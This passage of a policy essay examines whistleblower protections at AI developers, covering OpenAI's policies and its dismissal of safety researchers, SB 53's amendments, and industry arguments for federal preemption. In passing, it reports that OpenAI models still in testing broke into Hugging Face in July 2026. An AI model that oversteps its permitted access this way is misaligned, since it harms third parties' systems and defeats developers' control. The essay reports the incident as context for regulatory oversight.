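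Lehane answers that the rules should apply only to the few well-funded laboratories developing the most capable systems. He also argues that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because these laboratories now largely set their own rules. The strength of this reply to Kimura depends on where legislators set the threshold. A monitoring duty limited to SB 53's large developers would not apply to most start-ups, but one that covered every frontier developer could be a serious expense for a new competitor. Kimura thought the rules could both help OpenAI and be necessary.

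The charge has much less force against whistleblower protection. A ban on retaliation costs a small company very little unless it retaliates.

### The exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI's proposals for whistleblowers follow a damaging dispute with its former staff. The non-disparagement agreement that Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign in 2024 applied to other employees too. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that chief executive Sam Altman had to retreat from a policy that threatened to claw back stock options from departing employees who did not cooperate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported in June 2024 that OpenAI was removing the contested language.

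In July, whistleblowers took a broader complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that OpenAI's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could penalise workers for raising concerns with federal regulators. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, which summarises the Washington Post's report, adds that the agreements allegedly made workers waive their federal right to whistleblower compensation. If the allegations are true, the agreements could have discouraged workers from reporting to the government, which is the kind of disclosure whistleblower law most clearly protects.

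In the open letter published that June, current and former employees sought protection for more than such reports. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. OpenAI has not adopted that as a general rule.

### The raising-concerns policy

OpenAI first published its internal whistleblower policy in October 2024, when it was three pages long. The current version, dated 12 January 2026, is 13 pages long. OpenAI (2026) promises not to retaliate against employees, contractors or anyone else working for it who raises a concern in good faith. It defines good faith as having a reasonable belief. Workers may report any risk of harm that OpenAI's technology poses to customers, third parties or society. That makes the policy much broader than Anthropic's published policy.

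OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It names Congress and several agencies, and says staff can use the California Attorney General's hotline to report breaches of SB 53 or "potentially catastrophic safety issues." OpenAI runs an Integrity Line for anonymous reports and says the company has no access to metadata that could identify the sender. This partly closes SB 53's gap on unmasking anonymous reporters.

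OpenAI's next steps depend on how it classifies the report. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigates if the allegation is credible, and usually gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, its compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation. It promises to tell an anonymous reporter when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

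The skipped test that the engineer reported could be either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's plan for managing severe risks, as a safety concern, but it treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct. The engineer might not know whether the test was skipped deliberately when she reports it, and a large part of an investigation's purpose is to find out.

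In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier company's. It found that the policy significantly or partly addressed eight of the 13 recommendations AIWI had sent OpenAI on the earlier version. It also noted that OpenAI lets all employees use the anonymous channel, which SB 53 does not require. But the policy does not commit OpenAI to the monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors or annual notice of rights that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

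An internal promise may also not be enforceable, which is a more basic weakness. AIWI warns that American technology companies usually reserve the right to dismiss employees at will, and that a policy creates no legal rights unless it explicitly grants them and the employment contract does not disclaim them. If OpenAI broke its promise to the engineer, her best claim would still be under California law.

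### Talking to outside evaluators

OpenAI's policy protects reports to public authorities but treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. In the post announcing the current version, OpenAI (2026) said that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures.

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR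 was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' joint letter said he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

Koch, who leads AIWI, and two co-authors add in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that Wang said she had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. They accuse OpenAI of promising openness to evaluators and then punishing people for it. OpenAI has given few details to support its account, and outsiders can't yet tell whether the researchers exceeded their authority.

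Even if their account is right, whistleblower law may not help them. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who says California law protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety organisations. California's Attorney General had issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI that week over cybersecurity incidents. An employee who gave his office evidence of a violation would have had a much stronger claim to legal protection than one who gave it to an evaluator.

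Twenty House Democrats later asked Altman to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, Constantin (2026) reported on 31 October in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The protection in OpenAI's blueprint would probably not cover a case like Korbak's, since a private evaluator is hardly an "appropriate authority." Yet OpenAI also wants Congress to require annual audits by independent third parties, and those auditors will depend on employees who can speak frankly. Bullock's caution makes sense for disclosures to any group an employee chooses, because a company could not keep its secrets if all such disclosures were protected. It is less persuasive for auditors the company must admit by law. Congress could protect employees who answer these auditors' questions while requiring the auditors to keep what they learn confidential.

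## Andreessen Horowitz, the trade associations and the other developers

Andreessen Horowitz, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm also known as a16z, has argued since 2025 that Congress, not the states, should regulate how AI models are built. Its main argument is that differing state rules hurt startups most. The firm invests in AI startups, which it calls Little Tech. It also argues that states should police harmful uses of AI instead of model development, and that some state laws burden interstate commerce so heavily that they are unconstitutional. Its main essays on the subject do not mention whistleblowers.

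### What a patchwork costs a startup

A startup often has no general counsel, so complying with a new state law can take engineers away from the product. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* says that differing laws may burden large platforms too, but "have the power to cripple Little Tech." In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Jai Ramaswamy, its chief legal officer, cite a study in which small companies' profits fell by 12% after the EU's privacy law took effect, compared with less than 5% for large ones.

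This is a reasonable worry about AI laws in general, but SB 53's main duties apply only to large developers. When the act passed, the San Francisco Public Press counted five companies subject to it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

Counts of state AI bills also overstate how many different rules frontier developers face. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those bills cover every AI subject. California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers, and the three laws are similar.

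CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The industry does not agree that small developers should be exempted. In September 2025, CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group, complained that SB 53 focused on large companies even though small ones could build equally dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

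### Harmful uses or model development

Andreessen Horowitz's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes that states keep enforcing their laws on fraud, discrimination, consumer protection and child safety when someone breaks them using AI. Congress would make the rules for developing models, because models cross state lines. The firm's *Who Regulates AI* warns that otherwise one large state could set the rules for the whole country.

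Some of the worst dangers arise before anyone uses a model. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. A law against harmful use might punish a hacker who later did the same thing, but it would not make a developer watch its models during tests. a16z proposes that a federal office test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or evading human control. That would be a sensible division of labour if Congress adopted it. Until then, keeping states from regulating model development would leave most of these risks to the companies' own judgement.

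### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have long read this power as also limiting what states may do, even where Congress has passed no law, and they call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause. It forbids states from discriminating against out-of-state businesses, burdening interstate commerce excessively, or controlling conduct wholly outside their borders. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that state AI laws rarely discriminate, so they base their case on the other two limits.

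The law firm Arnold & Porter set out the doctrine behind the argument for an industry group, the American Innovators Network, in *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, dated 2 December 2025. The argument gained official backing nine days later, when President Trump signed an executive order directing a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

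The Supreme Court set the test for burdens on interstate commerce in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). It held that a law that treats local and outside businesses alike is valid unless its burden on that commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The Court struck down an Arizona order that required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state, instead of at its plant across the border in California, so that the boxes would show where the fruit came from.

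*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made that test harder to use against a state. The Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, although the cost fell largely on farmers elsewhere. Farmers could apply the rule to all their pigs, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy write that a majority found the burden insufficient, but only four of the five justices who upheld the law did. The fifth, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, thought it might be substantial but said judges could not weigh it against a moral interest in animal welfare. All nine justices rejected a general rule against state laws with effects in other states.

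Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack the farmers' options. A developer who releases an open-source model cannot keep it out of New York, and a company that gives its chatbot away has no price to raise. A safety report describes the whole model, so the company cannot limit the report to one state's customers. They also doubt the benefits, because a malicious developer could complete all the required paperwork and still release a harmful product.

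This reasoning is most persuasive for open-source startups facing a law that could block a release, as an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act might have done. It is weaker against SB 53, which is not among their examples, because a large developer can publish one framework and use it in every state. As for benefits, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that transparency rules are "evidence-generating policy" that helps legislators aim later rules at real harms.

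Legal opinion is unsettled. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas argues in Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, that *Ross* does not permit many of the bills before state legislatures because they would impose one state's preferences on residents of other states. But in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee, he also cites research describing scholars' doubts about the rule against regulating beyond a state's borders. Farlow points out in *Hal 9000 “among the Several States”* that Congress clearly had the power to impose the moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025. The Senate's vote would not save an unconstitutional state law in court, but it makes it harder to claim that Congress wants the states to stay out.

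By April 2026 the firm was less confident that courts could settle the matter. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote that judges almost never have the data to compare a law's costs with its benefits. They want states to estimate those costs and benefits before passing an AI law, then check the results every six to twelve months. For now the lack of data probably helps the states, because a challenger has to show that a law's burden is clearly excessive.

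### Whether the case reaches whistleblower rules

Very little of this applies to a ban on retaliation, which costs a startup almost nothing to obey and does not dictate how anyone builds or uses a model. A company can also follow California's rule for its California staff and other rules elsewhere, as employers already do with wages and sick leave. Perault and Ramaswamy say developers don't have that option with a model. A dispute could still arise over someone who works remotely from another state for a California company, but all state employment law has that problem.

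The firm recognises that fear can keep useful information from the government. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault propose an anonymous portal for companies to report their compliance costs to the Commerce Department, because companies "may fear regulatory reprisal." The paper does not extend the idea to employees, who have a similar reason to stay quiet if they know about a dangerous model.

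Whistleblowers could still lose a good deal under a16z's federal plan, because it would remove duties whose breach they might report. The firm released the plan in the week after the executive order of December 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*. The plan would require developers of the more powerful models to disclose each model's builder, release date, intended uses, languages and licence terms, and the period its training data covers. It would not require them to publish or follow a safety framework.

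If Congress enacted that plan and displaced state rules on model development, the San Francisco engineer would face the same gap as in the first year of the June House draft. However, no federal framework duty would later close it.

The FRONTIER Act would require far more of developers than the roadmap does, and a proposed revision would move it away from a single national standard. Representative Trahan released a summary of the revision on 19 November. It describes "floor preemption," which would leave more protective state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast reported on 29 November that she had not yet released the full text. If the text matches the summary, California could probably go on enforcing its framework duty, and the engineer would still have a violation to report.

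A federal floor might not satisfy CCIA, which has also opposed individual state laws. In May 2026, it asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment," but he signed it.

### Leading the Future

Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have also put millions of dollars into Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). In *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, Stan (2026) contrasts the group's efforts to preempt state AI laws with OpenAI's praise for reverse federalism.

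In New York, the group accepted a state law and tried to change its content. The San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future and OpenAI lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to bring the RAISE Act into line with SB 53. Hochul then sent legislators a draft that replaced their entire bill with California's text, almost word for word. The sponsors resisted and kept some stronger provisions. A full copy of SB 53 would have given New York an anonymous reporting channel for whistleblowers, but only for the few employees who count as covered.

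### The associations' objections to SB 53

Trade associations, unlike a16z, directly criticized SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents without giving their reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and explained why in a joint letter on the 5 September text. They therefore still objected after legislators had narrowed the protections.

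The three associations argued that the bill rewrote whistleblower law "for just one industry" when existing law was already strong. They cited the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act and state protections for employees who report illegal conduct or unsafe working conditions. They also wanted a clear line between what an employee may and may not report. They said researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk, so people would interpret a "specific and substantial danger" differently.

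They were right that existing law covers some of the same ground, since section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports a breach of the act. Their other examples don't cover employees who report dangers that are legal. The rule on working conditions would help someone exposed to a hazard at work, but not someone who fears that a model will help strangers make a weapon. Sarbanes-Oxley mainly protects people who report fraud at public companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private at the time. Governor Newsom's expert panel had noted in June that releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy "may not violate any existing laws."

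The complaint about vagueness is stronger, and LawAI makes a similar criticism of the definition of catastrophic risk. But a clearer definition could also be broader, such as any serious danger to public safety.

### The amendments of September 2025

The committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a hearing on 16 July, describes a bill that protected more than a developer's own employees and contractors. The bill also barred developers from silencing outside organisations that assessed catastrophic risks for them, or those organisations' staff, when they reported to the government or to the developer.

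The amendments of 2 to 5 September limited the new chapter to safety staff. They excluded contractors, board members, auditors and red-teamers (specialists who attack a model to find its weaknesses), as the committee noted. The danger an employee reported now had to be "specific and substantial" and come from a single incident, whereas the July text had also counted a course of conduct. The amendments made reporting easier in one respect, by lowering the casualty threshold from more than 100 people to more than 50.

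The act protects a covered employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a catastrophic danger. She doesn't have to wait for the harm to happen or prove later that she was right. The San Francisco Public Press made the act sound narrower when it wrote that employees now had protection only if someone had already come to harm, if they correctly predicted a catastrophe, or if the company had broken the law. The critical safety incidents the newspaper lists, most of which involve actual injury or death, help define which jobs the act covers. They don't limit what a covered employee may report.

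Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, told the newspaper that the companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. Gandhi thought that if too many people qualified for whistleblower protection, more of them might use it unfairly. He said Encode took seriously the companies' wish to protect trade secrets and not to be "dragged in public or in private because of whistleblowers."

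But the bill already dealt with much of this worry, because it did not expressly protect disclosures to the press and it exempted whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from California's public records law. Protecting more employees could still lead to more mistaken reports and lawsuits. Excluding contractors and most staff to prevent that has a serious drawback, because they may be the only people who see a particular failure.

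The available records do not show who wrote the changes. The committee wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns" and listed the removal of contractors among the changes, but it did not say whose wording they used. Wiener's spokesman said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener had also held talks with TechNet. When the newspaper asked for legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee supplied letters to other committees but no communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption.

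### Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The committee's September 2025 list of SB 53's supporters and opponents includes none of these four companies. After Newsom signed the bill, the San Francisco Public Press reported that Google had taken no public position on it and that Meta had launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation.

A company can let its trade association oppose a bill publicly instead of doing so itself. David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate hearing in 2024 that technology lobbyists seeking to weaken California bills were "sometimes hiding behind industry groups." Even so, the objections of TechNet and CCIA are not evidence of Google's or Meta's views on whistleblowers, because an association's letter does not show what each member wanted.

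xAI has taken the Commerce Clause argument to court. In April 2026 it sued to overturn Colorado's AI Act, partly on that ground, as Ramaswamy and Perault reported that month. The Colorado law concerns discrimination by automated systems, so the suit reveals nothing about xAI's attitude to whistleblowers. If xAI won on that ground, other companies might challenge state rules on model development, but a ban on retaliation would be a much harder target.

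By AIWI's count, all four were behind OpenAI and Anthropic on published whistleblower policies at the end of 2025. SB 53 has required Google, Meta and xAI to run anonymous reporting channels since January 2026, but it doesn't require them to publish the channels' rules, so outsiders may be unable to compare the protections the companies offer.

AIWI rates OpenAI's policy highest, but it bases that rating on written promises, and OpenAI still dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. Conduct can be just as hard to judge at companies without a published policy. Google fired the AI ethics researcher Margaret Mitchell in 2021 after she protested a colleague's dismissal, but the company said she had broken its rules on confidential documents. The San Francisco Public Press cites a Washington Post report that Meta used aggressive legal tactics against employees who had exposed its conduct,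 some of whom then spent years out of work.
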